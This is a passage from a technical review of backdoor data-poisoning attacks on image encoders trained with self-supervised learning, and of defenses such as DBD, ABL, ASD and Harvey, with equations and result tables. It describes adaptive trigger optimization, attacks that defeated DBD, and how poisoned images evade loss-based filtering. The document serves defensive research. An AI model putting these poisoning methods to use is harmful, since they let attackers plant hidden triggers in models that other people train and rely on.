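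The ablation is also relevant to an objection to stage 2. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ASD, argues that training the head on the whole poisoned dataset can itself plant the backdoor. The paper uses this to explain why DBD failed against the input-aware attack in its tests, with a 100% attack success rate on CIFAR-10.

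The danger seems small for the attacks in the table, since a head trained on all the false labels reached at most 12.19% attack success. The input-aware attack might be different. If the encoder's features capture its triggers, the head can learn to use them, the false labels will get a low loss, and stage 3 will train on them as trusted data. Measuring attack success at the end of stage 2 would test this explanation. A linear head can only use what the encoder provides, so if Gao and colleagues are right, the problem begins in stage 1. Training the head on fewer false labels would reduce the damage but leave the trigger in the features.

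### MoCo-v2 and BYOL in place of SimCLR

Huang and colleagues expected any self-supervised method to work if it gives visually similar images similar features. To check this, they replaced SimCLR with two alternatives and left the other stages unchanged.

MoCo-v2 also trains the encoder to match two views of the same image and distinguish them from views of other images. It keeps features from earlier batches in a queue for comparison, so it does not need very large batches. BYOL trains one network to predict the features that a second network produces for another view of the same image, without comparing different images. The second network's weights are a slowly updated average of the first's.

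| Pretraining method | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.41% / 0.96% | 92.18% / 1.73% | 91.20% / 0.39% |
| MoCo-v2 | 93.01% / 1.21% | 92.42% / 0.24% | 91.69% / 1.30% |
| BYOL | 91.98% / 0.82% | 91.38% / 0.51% | 91.37% / 1.28% |

Each cell again gives clean accuracy and then attack success on CIFAR-10. For any one attack, the three methods differ by at most 1.5 percentage points on either measure. Unlike SimCLR and MoCo-v2, BYOL does not push the features of different images apart, so its result suggests that the defense does not depend on doing so.

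The test is narrower than the claim that any method will work. All three methods tested make two randomly altered views of each image and train the encoder to give them similar features. Huang and colleagues believe that these alterations protect the encoder by damaging the trigger, but they did not test a method without them. An encoder can also learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, for example, and an encoder trained that way might respond quite differently to a small square trigger.

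### A trigger designed against DBD

The attacks discussed so far were designed for ordinary training. An attacker who knows about DBD can choose a trigger to defeat it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Huang and colleagues designed one to make the triggered images form a separate cluster even after self-supervised pretraining. This would recreate the conditions under which a supervised encoder fails, because the head could learn to label that cluster "cat" as easily as it learns a real class.

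Their attacker has the entire clean dataset and trains an encoder $g$ on it as a stand-in, or surrogate, for the one the defender will train. Let $x_1, \dots, x_M$ be the images chosen for poisoning and $G(x;t)$ the image $x$ with trigger $t$. Let $\bar g'$ be the average features of the triggered images, $\bar g_k$ the average features of class $k$, and $d$ the Euclidean distance. With $K$ classes, the attacker solves

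$$\min_t \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} d\big(g(G(x_i;t)),\, \bar g'\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(\bar g',\, \bar g_k\big)$$

The first term pulls the triggered images toward their common center, and the second pushes that center away from the centers of the real classes. The trigger could cover all 32×32 pixels, and the original picture did not have to remain recognizable. Huang and colleagues allowed this because they found it very hard to make triggered images cluster under self-supervised learning.

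DBD reduced the attack success rate from 99.70% with no defense to 1.02%, with 93.21% clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the attacker optimized the trigger for one encoder. The defender's encoder starts from different random values and changes differently during training, so a trigger that exploits details of the first encoder may not work on the defender's.

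This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the two success rates don't show whether the triggered images formed a cluster even in the attacker's own encoder. If they did, the trigger failed to transfer; otherwise, the optimization had failed before the defense was applied. We can't tell which happened from the undefended result, because ordinary training learns almost any consistent pattern paired with a false label.

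An attacker can also work on the problem of poor transfer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, optimized their trigger while repeatedly training a surrogate encoder on the poisoned data. An inner loop trains the surrogate for some self-supervised steps, and an outer loop adjusts the trigger so that triggered images get features similar to those of the target class. The attacker regularly resets the surrogate to new random values, so the trigger has to work for many encoders at different points in their training.

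Optimized triggers like these can still work after the victim retrains the encoder. Sun and colleagues used SimSiam for their surrogate, added the trigger to images of the target class and poisoned 1% of the training set, equivalent to a tenth of one CIFAR-10 class. The trigger changed no pixel by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 91.27% when the victim used SimCLR instead of SimSiam and 94.78% when it used BYOL. The victims in these tests trained an encoder and then a classifier on top of it, without DBD's selection of labels or its fine-tuning, so the results don't show that the attack defeats DBD.

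Gao and colleagues broke DBD with a trigger they had designed to test ASD. Their attacker trains a clean surrogate model and searches for a trigger that makes the loss gradient small on poisoned samples and large on clean ones. The gradient, which determines how much a training step changes the model, is small when the model already predicts a sample's label, so the search probably favors triggers that resemble features of the target class.

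When changes to each pixel were limited to 4, 8, 16 or 32 brightness levels, the attack's success rates against DBD were 0.2%, 0.7%, 0.8% and 99.9%. At the 32-level limit, the same trigger succeeded only 1.2% of the time against ASD, so it did not fool just any classifier, and the model trained with DBD had learned the backdoor.

These are single results from researchers presenting a rival method, but they show that one failed attack is weak evidence of a defense's robustness. If Gao and colleagues had stopped at 16 levels, DBD would have looked robust to their attack as well. In the earlier adaptive attack, Huang and colleagues let their attacker repaint the entire image, so attack strength alone does not explain the different results. The two attacks optimized for different objectives, and a defense that stops an attack with one objective may still fail against an attack with another.

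## Whether pretraining without labels learns the trigger

Huang and colleagues rely on DBD's first stage to keep the trigger out of the encoder. In their account, the strong random alterations in self-supervised pretraining damage the trigger so badly that it becomes "unlearnable". Yet other researchers have planted working backdoors in encoders trained without labels, with the same pretraining methods and no control over the training. Much of the conflict comes from running three claims together:

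- The features can detect the trigger. To test this, train a linear probe to tell stamped images from unstamped ones.
- The features place triggered images near the target class. To test this, train a head on clean, correctly labeled images and measure the attack success rate.
- A head trained on poisoned labels can connect the trigger to the target label. Huang and colleagues tested this when they fitted a head to all of the CIFAR-10 labels, including the false ones.

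Suppose an encoder has only three features, which measure how froglike an image is, how catlike it is and whether it carries the square. If a stamped frog gets the features (1, 0, 1), the encoder detects the square but contains no backdoor of its own. A head trained on clean images, where the last feature is always 0, learns nothing about that feature and will probably still classify the stamped frog as a frog. A head trained on false labels can learn that the feature means "cat". But if the stamped frog gets (0.1, 0.9, 1), the encoder itself contains a backdoor, because almost any accurate head will classify the frog as a cat, even one trained only on correct labels.

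### A rigid patch on one category

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can create a backdoored encoder by altering unlabeled images. The attacker pastes a patch on photographs of one category and puts them on the web, where someone collecting training data may download them. The attacker doesn't control the training and is assumed to know nothing about the victim's network or settings. Huang and colleagues set this work aside because they mistakenly believed the attack required control of the training.

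In the proposed mechanism, the network learns the trigger because detecting it is an easy way to reduce the loss. Two views of a dog can look quite different, so matching them is hard, but a rigid patch looks almost the same in both. If the patch appears only in images of Rottweilers, the network learns it as part of the context of a Rottweiler. At test time, the patch alone then moves other images toward that class.

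Saha and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 1,300 training images per class. They pasted a 50×50-pixel patch at random positions on half of the target class's training images, about 650 images or 0.5% of the whole set. After pretraining, they trained a classifier on 1% of the labels, all of them correct. They then pasted the patch on the 5,000 validation images and counted how many images from other classes the classifier assigned to the target class. The table shows averages over ten pairs of target class and patch.

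| Pretraining method | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Attack success, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9.3% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 16.8% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1.2% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1.3% |
| Masked autoencoder | 13 | 82 | 1.7% |

MSF is a variant of BYOL that also pulls each image toward its nearest neighbors. The counts behind these averages vary widely by target class. With BYOL, the count was 289 when the target was a vacuum cleaner and 3,682 when it was a gas mask. The attack was also stronger with more poisoned images. When Saha and colleagues stamped the trigger on every image in the target class (1% of the dataset), MoCo v2's average rose to 1,683, while poisoning 0.05% of the dataset had almost no effect.

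Stamping the trigger patch on every Rottweiler image in the full ImageNet poisoned 0.1% of the dataset. The classifier then labeled many triggered images as Dobermans, bull terriers and other breeds, as well as Rottweilers. This fits a backdoor in the features, where the patch moves an image into the region of feature space that dog images occupy and the classification head determines the breed.

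A control experiment supports part of the mechanism. When only one of the two views of each poisoned image carried the patch, MoCo v2's count fell from 461 to 52. The patch apparently helps match the two views only when both contain it.

### Pretraining that does not match two views

Saha and colleagues predicted that Jigsaw and RotNet would resist the attack because neither method trains a network to match two views of an image. Jigsaw trains the network to put shuffled pieces of an image in order, and RotNet trains it to predict how far an image has been rotated. The prediction held, but both methods learn weak features. Their clean accuracy was about 20%, compared with 50% to 62% for the methods that match views, and an encoder that barely separates the classes cannot reliably place a triggered image near one of them.

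RotNet's results also show why detection and placement need separate tests. A classifier trained with 10% of the labels correctly classified 34.6% of triggered images on a clean RotNet encoder and 26.6% on a poisoned one, but the poisoned encoder did not increase the number assigned to the target class. It had evidently become more sensitive to the patch without tying it to the target. A plausible reason is that a fixed colored pattern shows which way up the picture is, so detecting it helps with RotNet's task on any image.

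With the masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden parts of an image, false positives rose about sixfold, but only to 1.7% of the images. Its clean accuracy was about 64%, so weak features don't explain its resistance to the backdoor. Saha and colleagues suggest that either the method resists because it does not pull different views of an image together, or fine-tuning removed the backdoor. They fine-tuned this whole network on clean labels but left the other encoders frozen.

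Fine-tuning can greatly weaken a backdoor. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* that full fine-tuning on clean labels cut the success of one attack on a SimCLR encoder from 74.5% to 24.6% on ImageNet-100, though only from 88.2% to 70.4% on CIFAR-10. The masked autoencoder result is therefore weak evidence about the encoder before fine-tuning. An encoder trained to reconstruct hidden pixels might represent a trigger patch accurately, and a head trained on false labels could use that representation.

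### CTRL and triggers that cover the whole image

Cropping is a serious obstacle to learning a small patch as a trigger. A random 16×16 crop of a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image has 289 possible positions, and only one includes all of a 2×2 square in a given corner. Two independent crops therefore both include that square about once in 83,500 tries, whereas they both include a square in the center 61% of the time.

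Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, found the same contrast in practice. They added a 5×5 patch to target-class images making up 1% of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The attack succeeded between 33% and 53% of the time when the patch was placed at random positions. When the patch was always in the lower right corner, the success rate fell to about 11%, roughly what guessing among ten classes would achieve.

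The CTRL attack uses a trigger that covers the whole image. The attacker separates the image's color from its brightness, because people notice small changes in color less than in brightness. A discrete cosine transform then expresses each color channel as a sum of waves. The attacker strengthens the waves at two chosen frequencies and converts the result back into an image. The faint pattern repeats across the image, so most crops contain some of it.

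With 1% of the whole set poisoned, all from the target class, a classifier trained on top of the encoder gave these attack success rates:

| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100, reduced to 64×64 pixels | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

The baselines are about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other two datasets, which is what failed attacks scored in these tests. Poisoning 1% of the whole set takes a tenth of the target class in CIFAR-10, but as many images as a full class in the 100-class datasets. With SimCLR, the success rate was still close to 50% on CIFAR-10 at 0.5% of the whole set, and 12% on CIFAR-100 at 0.1%. Li and colleagues report a 99% success rate in their abstract, but reaching it requires a test-time trigger five times as strong as the one in the training images.

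### How the trigger's features merge with the target's

Li and colleagues explain CTRL with a simplified model. Let $f(x)$ be the features of a target-class image $x$, $f(r)$ the features of the trigger and $x_*$ the triggered image. They assume that the features mix linearly, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$$

Self-supervised training increases the similarity of two views of the triggered image. With a plus sign for the other view, that similarity is

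$$f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right]$$

The expression in brackets grows when the trigger's features resemble those of the image that contains it. If every image with the trigger shows a cat, training pulls the trigger's features toward those of cats. Li and colleagues call this entanglement.

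They also derive a lower bound on the expected similarity between a triggered image from another class and a clean image of the target class:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}_*)^\top f(x)\right] \geq \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\tilde{x}_*$ is the triggered image and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The bound rises with $\alpha$ until $\alpha = 1-\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ and then falls, which suggests that a trigger can be too strong. A falling lower bound does not prove that the similarity falls, so Li and colleagues measured it. They added the trigger to 1,000 images and found each one's 100 nearest neighbors among altered clean images. As the trigger got stronger, the share of neighbors from the target class rose from 0 to 100% and then dropped back toward 0. Attack success followed the same curve with a lag. With supervised training, attack success rose to about 100% and stayed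 there.

When the trigger dominates the features, the triggered images move away from the target class. The encoder detects the trigger very well, but a head trained on clean labels shows no backdoor. A head trained on false labels could still give those images any label the attacker wants. Huang and colleagues tried to create this situation with their own adaptive attack on DBD.

### What the random alterations can and cannot remove

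Augmentation can fully protect the encoder against some triggers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, consider a perfectly trained encoder, which gives identical features to every altered version of an image. If the trigger is one of those alterations, a frog image with the trigger has the same features as every other altered version of that image. The encoder therefore cannot contain a backdoor for that trigger, and no head using its features could detect the trigger.

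Real encoders are imperfect, and most triggers only resemble the alterations. Zhang and colleagues tested three triggers that people barely notice: WaNet's warp, a photo filter, and ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. All three were much less effective on self-supervised encoders than on supervised classifiers. A SimCLR network also had trouble telling WaNet images from ordinary altered ones. The attacker in these tests controlled the encoder's training, which gives more power than poisoning data, so these triggers would probably do no better through poisoned data alone. Zhang and colleagues also used that control to optimize a new trigger whose color changes differ from the usual alterations, and it succeeded 99% of the time on average.

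CTRL's success depends heavily on which alterations the victim uses. Li and colleagues trained with cropping, flipping, color changes and conversion to gray, but their list does not include Gaussian blur, a common addition. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, ran CTRL on CIFAR-10 both ways:

| Pretraining method | CTRL without blur | CTRL with blur |
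|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 40.1% | 11.2% |
| BYOL | 67.9% | 13.4% |
| SimSiam | 68.5% | 13.4% |
| SimCLR | 81.1% | 22.0% |

Blur gave this protection without reducing clean accuracy, which was two to three points higher with it. Huang and colleagues included blur in their pretraining, so CTRL's original success rates do not apply directly to DBD.

An attacker can also exploit random cropping. In the attack that Chen and colleagues introduced, each poisoned picture has a target-class photograph on one side and a photograph of something else, stamped with the trigger, on the other. Random cropping often takes one view from each side, and the loss then pulls the stamped picture toward the target class. With about 650 such pictures in ImageNet-100, 0.5% of the whole set, attack success was 64.8% with SimCLR, 71.4% with BYOL, 84.8% with MoCo v2 and 97.1% with SimSiam. In a defense test, turning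 off random cropping reduced attack success from 82.3% to 0.9%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 66.1% to 36.1%.

This seems to contradict the control experiment by Saha and colleagues, in which a patch in only one view hardly worked. The results probably differ because of what else the views contain. In the control experiment, both views came from the same target-class photograph, so the network could match them without the patch. In the combined pictures, the two views have little in common, so the network has to connect the stamped picture with the target to match them.

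### The same trigger on one class or on many

The most effective attacks put the trigger, or the picture it accompanies, in one category. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of that choice while studying an attacker who has no labels but can use a pretrained encoder to find a group of similar images.

One of their methods sorts the images into clusters and poisons images from a small one. The other scores each image $x$ by

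$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i - \sum_{i=M+1}^{2M} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the features of $x$ and those of its $i$-th closest image, and $M$ is the number of images to poison. A high score means that the $M$ closest images form a tight group, well separated from its surroundings. The attacker poisons the group with the highest score. The method takes about ten seconds on one graphics card if a pretrained encoder is available.

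Wang and colleagues then put a 3×3 patch on 6% of the CIFAR-10 pretraining images and trained SimCLR. The runs differed only in which images were patched. Because this attacker cannot choose a target class, attack success is measured for the class that receives the most triggered images.

| How the attacker chose the images | Share from the most common class | Attack success | Accuracy on triggered images |
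|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.7% | 14.9% | 68.5% |
| By similarity score | 90.4% | 88.2% | 19.6% |
| By clustering | 86.9% | 98.8% | 11.0% |
| With the true labels, two target classes | 100% | 95.3% and 99.6% | 14.1% and 10.4% |

The patch, the number of poisoned images and the random alterations were the same throughout, so a model could learn this patch despite the alterations. Yet the patch produced almost no targeted backdoor when spread over all of the classes. The similarity score also worked with other methods, though less well, with results of between 41% and 62% for MoCo v2, BYOL and Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10, and 55% and 70% for the newer DINO and MoCo-v3 on ImageNet-100.

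Dirty-label poison aimed at "cat" resembles stamping the trigger on randomly chosen images. In Li and colleagues' model, it pulls the trigger's features toward an average of the nine other classes. That can explain why DBD's encoder does not place stamped images near cats, even when the trigger survives cropping. DBD's own tests fit this explanation: of the five positions that Huang and colleagues tried for a square trigger, the center had the lowest attack success, at 0.51%. It should have had the highest if cropping were the main protection. However, those tests used the full defense, so they do not isolate the encoder's effect.

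When only one class is poisoned, pretraining without labels can make the attack more successful. Chen and colleagues trained supervised and self-supervised models on Saha and colleagues' poisoned images. On ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded 24.8% of the time after supervised training and 33.9% to 70.2% of the time after self-supervised pretraining. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded more often after supervised training (80.9%) than after self-supervised pretraining (40.1% to 69.2%).

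### Where the evidence still conflicts

Spreading the trigger over many classes breaks its link to the target, but the encoder may still learn to detect it. In SimCLR with batches of 512 images and a 5% poisoning rate, about 26 images in each batch carry the trigger. If the trigger survives in both views of an image, detecting it helps the network match them, because it can narrow the search for a triggered view's partner from 1,023 views to about 51. This is true whether the triggered images are all cats or come from nine classes.

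Some results suggest that encoders do learn the trigger. Wang and colleagues also overlaid Blend's Hello Kitty picture on randomly chosen images. Accuracy was only 47.7% on triggered images, compared with 86.5% on clean ones, and 26.6% of the triggered images were assigned to a single class. Part of that loss comes from the overlay itself, which makes any picture harder to recognize. Saha and colleagues controlled for this by also testing clean encoders. When they stamped patches on a random 5% of the whole training set, accuracy on triggered images averaged 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for clean encoders. Most of the difference came from one of the five patches, which lowered accuracy by 16 points, while the other four lowered it by about 2 points on average.

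The closest measurement for DBD comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained a head on false labels and found that it mostly failed to learn the backdoor. But they pretrained the encoder for 100 epochs, while Wang and colleagues pretrained theirs for 500 on CIFAR-10. Longer pretraining might make the trigger easier to read from the features or make the features less sensitive to it.

Researchers also disagree about how vulnerable undefended encoders are. For Saha and colleagues' patch on ImageNet-100, Li and colleagues measured success rates of 5.5% to 10.2% on their reduced images, while Chen and colleagues found 33.9% to 70.2%. Sun and colleagues' bi-level attack reached about 99% on CIFAR-10 in Chen and colleagues' tests, but its optimized trigger already worked on clean encoders 80% to 90% of the time. Poisoning added only 9 to 18 points, so most of the success came from a trigger that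 already looks like the target class to an encoder.

Work from 2026 has not settled how large the threat is. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) lists six attacks on image-only contrastive learning that need only poisoned data. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) report 87.2% for the bi-level attack on a SimSiam encoder trained on ImageNet-100. A year earlier, the same group measured 31.6% for that combination, or 23.1 points after subtracting the clean encoder's rate.

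## Choosing clean samples by low loss

DBD treats the half of the training samples with the lowest loss as clean, while Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), an earlier defense, treats the samples with the lowest loss as poisoned. Both rules can work because they apply to different models. ABL uses a network trained on the labels in the ordinary way, which fits the false labels easily because of the trigger. DBD uses an encoder that does not pick up the trigger, so the false labels are hard to fit and their loss stays high.

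### When low loss marks poison

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a small network, WideResNet-16-1, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean samples separately. For all nine attacks they plotted, the loss fell faster on the poisoned samples. For six of them, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. This loss also fell faster when the attack was stronger or the poisoning rate higher.

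Li and colleagues found that deleting the samples with the lowest loss early in training doesn't work as a defense. Under BadNets, they took the 1% of CIFAR-10 samples with the lowest loss after 20 epochs, and only 26% were poisoned, because the network had also fitted many clean images by then. Deleting samples earlier misses the poisoned ones whose loss is still high, and some attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned samples.

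ABL changes the loss during the first 20 epochs so that clean samples cannot catch up. If $\ell$ is a sample's cross-entropy, the network minimizes

$$\mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

Training lowers a sample's loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but below 0.5 the sign flips and training raises it again. Most clean samples therefore hover around a cross-entropy of 0.5, which means a probability of $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, for the given label. The loss on poisoned samples drops so quickly that it ends up well below 0.5. With this change, all 500 CIFAR-10 images that ABL isolated were poisoned.

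Those 500 images are only a tenth of the poisoned data. When Li and colleagues deleted them and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. ABL instead uses them to unlearn the backdoor. It trains on the whole dataset for 60 more epochs, then spends 20 epochs raising the loss on the isolated images while lowering it on the rest. This cut BadNets' attack success to 3.04% with no loss of clean accuracy, though Blend still succeeded 16.23% of the time. DBD has a harder task because it must keep nearly all the poisoned images out of its clean pool, while ABL can work with a small set that is almost entirely poisoned.

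### When low loss marks clean data

Networks usually fit correct labels before they memorize random wrong ones, according to several studies cited in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019). Poisoned labels are an exception because the trigger predicts them. DBD's encoder is meant to remove this exception, so that a frog image stamped with the trigger and labeled "cat" has a high loss, like an ordinary labeling error.

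DBD's rule works only when the features are free of the backdoor. The defender sees a group of low-loss samples either way and cannot tell from the losses alone whether they are clean or poisoned.

### Cross-entropy and its reverse

Both DBD and ASD rank samples with symmetric cross-entropy, which Wang and colleagues designed for wrong labels. Let $q_k$ be 1 for the given label $y$ and 0 for every other class, let $p_k$ be the predicted probability of class $k$, and write $p$ for $p_y$. Ordinary cross-entropy is

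$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k = -\ln p$$

Reverse cross-entropy swaps the two distributions:

$$\ell_{\text{RCE}} = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

This requires the logarithm of zero, which Wang and colleagues replace with a negative constant, $-C$. The given label contributes nothing, since $\ln 1 = 0$, and the other probabilities add up to $1-p$. So

$$\ell_{\text{RCE}} = C\sum_{k \neq y} p_k = C(1-p)$$

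Symmetric cross-entropy is the weighted sum

$$\ell_{\text{SCE}} = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{RCE}}$$

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. If $C = -\ln 10^{-5} \approx 11.51$, the losses for four samples are:

| Sample | $p$ | Cross-entropy | Reverse | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frog, correct label | 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.30 | 2.32 |
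| Difficult frog, correct label | 0.30 | 1.20 | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| Stamped frog labeled "cat", trigger not learned | 0.05 | 3.00 | 10.94 | 11.24 |
| Stamped frog labeled "cat", trigger learned | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

All three losses fall as $p$ rises, so for any one model they rank the samples in the same order. A defender who keeps the lowest-loss half gets the same clean pool with each loss. Huang and colleagues found that symmetric cross-entropy separates poisoned from clean samples much better than ordinary cross-entropy, but they also trained the head with the loss they were testing, so any improvement in the ranking must come from that training.

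Each sample raises the score of its own label through a gradient of size $1-p$ under cross-entropy and $Cp(1-p)$ under reverse cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the gradient is 0.95 for the stamped frog at $p = 0.05$ and 0.20 for the ordinary frog at $p = 0.80$, so the false label has nearly five times the influence of the correct one. With symmetric cross-entropy, the gradients are 0.64 and 1.86, so the false label has about a third of the influence. The head is then less likely to fit labels to which it already assigns low probability.

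Wang and colleagues also prove that reverse cross-entropy tolerates labeling errors that depend only on the true class, provided that each wrong label is rarer within a class than the correct one and that some classifier fits the correct labels perfectly. In a dirty-label attack, the errors also depend on the trigger. At a 10% poisoning rate, only about one frog image in nine is relabeled "cat", which meets the rarity condition for the class as a whole, but every frog image stamped with the trigger has the wrong label. The guarantee is therefore relevant only if the encoder's features do not capture the trigger.

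### How much poison stays in the clean pool

Let $\rho$ be the poisoning rate of the dataset, $\kappa$ the share of samples in the clean pool and $r$ the share of poisoned samples that the defense catches, meaning that it puts them in the suspicious pool. The poisoning rate of the clean pool is then

$$\rho_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\rho(1-r)}{\kappa}$$

A random split that keeps a share $\kappa$ of the samples removes a share $1-\kappa$ of the poisoned ones, which leaves the poisoning rate unchanged. DBD keeps half of the samples, so it has to remove more than half of the poisoned ones to lower the rate.

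Zhao and Wressnegger measured how well DBD filters out poisoned images on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 of the 50,000 images poisoned. Under the Blend attack, DBD with a ResNet-18 caught 2,097 of them (41.94%). DBD kept the labels of the 25,000 images it selected as clean and discarded the rest. The other 2,903 poisoned images were in this clean pool and made up 11.61% of it, compared with 10% of the original dataset.

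The results for five attacks show the share of poisoned samples that DBD caught. Trojan is a dirty-label attack whose trigger is a small, optimized patch.

| Dataset and network | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.5% | 55.6% | 41.9% | 42.1% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 91.0% | 86.3% | 91.2% | 21.9% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 100% | 99.7% | 60.3% | 71.6% | 99.8% |
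| GTSRB, WideResNet-16-1 | 14.8% | 12.6% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 85.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 4.1% |

Huang and colleagues had found only 6 of 2,500 Blend images in DBD's clean pool, so it caught 99.8%. Part of the gap comes from how Zhao and Wressnegger chose the images to poison. They drew them from all classes, so about 500 of the 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images already belonged to the target class. Those images carry the trigger but have correct labels, and a good encoder will give them a low loss. DBD could therefore hardly catch more than about 90% of the poison, which is close to its best results on CIFAR-10, but this limit does not explain a figure as low as 41.94%.

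On Tiny-ImageNet, DBD was far worse at selecting clean samples than a random split would have been. Nearly all of the 10,000 poisoned images ended up in the pool of 50,000 that it treated as clean, so the poisoning rate rose from 10% in the full training set to between 19.2% and 19.9% in the pool. DBD then trained on these images' false labels as trusted data.

Zhao and Wressnegger attribute DBD's failure on this dataset to the difficulty of learning good features, which they say makes the losses of clean and poisoned samples overlap. But if the losses just overlapped, DBD would catch about half of the poisoned samples, and it catches almost none. The losses therefore separate the two groups well, with the poisoned samples at the low end.

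The encoders may have learned the triggers, but label frequency could produce the same result even if they had not. After poisoning, about 10% of the images in each of the 200 classes have the target label, so a head that cannot detect the trigger should give that label a probability of roughly 10% on any image. On CIFAR-10, the correct class typically gets a much higher probability. With 200 classes and weak features, the correct class may often get less than 10%, and the false labels then have lower loss than most correct ones. Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the same labels without adding a trigger and checking whether DBD still selects those samples as clean.

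The GTSRB results also suggest that weak features are part of the problem, since DBD caught a much larger share of the poisoned samples with ResNet-18 than with the smaller network. With the smaller network, 17% of the samples DBD selected as clean were poisoned under BadNets, yet Zhao and Wressnegger report 0% attack success. DBD reselects its pool after every epoch, so the later pools may have been cleaner.

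### Harvey: a model trained to find the poison

Zhao and Wressnegger conclude that poisoned samples are easier to find than clean ones. A model that recognizes poison mostly has to learn one link between a trigger and a label, while a model that recognizes clean data has to learn every class, including its difficult images. Gao and colleagues found that these difficult clean images can have losses as high as those of poisoned samples, so ASD adds a separate step to recover them.

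Their defense, Harvey, deliberately trains a backdoored model, called the reference model, and uses it to identify the poison:

1. Harvey trains a network on all of the labels for 20 epochs. The half of the samples with the lowest reverse cross-entropy becomes the first poisoned set, and the rest becomes the first clean set.
2. It trains a new reference model from scratch over 20 rounds. In each round, the model trains for 10 epochs on the current poisoned set, then for one epoch to *raise* its loss on clean-set samples that it classifies correctly. Harvey splits the whole dataset again with this model and passes the lowest-loss half of the new poisoned set to the next round, along with a few samples of any class that is nearly missing.
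3. By the last round, the model is so biased toward the target label that most clean images of the target class also have a low loss. Harvey therefore re-examines the poisoned set with the reference model from the *first* round, which can still recognize these images, and returns those with a high loss to the clean set.
4. It trains the final model on the clean set in the ordinary way and discards the rest.

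The first split does not have to be accurate. Without its modified loss, ABL isolated a set in which 26% of samples were poisoned, which is too few for a useful filter but 2.6 times the rate in the dataset. A model trained on such a set learns the backdoor more strongly, so its next split contains more poisoned samples. Harvey also turns off random image alterations in its first three stages because they can damage the trigger.

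In the second stage, Harvey splits the data at a reverse cross-entropy of $C/2$. Since $\ell_{\text{RCE}} = C(1-p)$, this means that it treats a sample as poisoned if the reference model gives the sample's label a probability above one half. The cutoff therefore doesn't depend on the poisoning rate or on the choice of $C$. (The paper's printed value for the threshold, 4.6052, matches $C = -\ln 10^{-4}$ rather than its stated $-\ln 10^{-5}$, for which $C/2$ is about 5.76.)

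Zhao and Wressnegger argue that reverse cross-entropy itself separates the samples better than ordinary cross-entropy. When they split the samples with ordinary cross-entropy instead, clean accuracy under WaNet fell from 93.56% to 84.07%. But they set that version's cutoff at 5.0, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.7%, so Harvey treated many more clean samples as poison. The two losses rank samples identically, so the test compares only the cutoffs. The result still supports their practical point that a bounded loss makes it easy to choose a sensible cutoff.

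The next table gives the share of poisoned samples that Harvey caught, then its precision, which is the share of discarded samples that were poisoned.

| Dataset and network | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100% / 55.7% | 99.8% / 74.6% | 100% / 69.8% | 100% / 67.6% | 98.5% / 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 100% / 83.0% | 99.4% / 76.0% | 99.5% / 73.3% | 99.8% / 53.0% | 99.5% / 49.9% |
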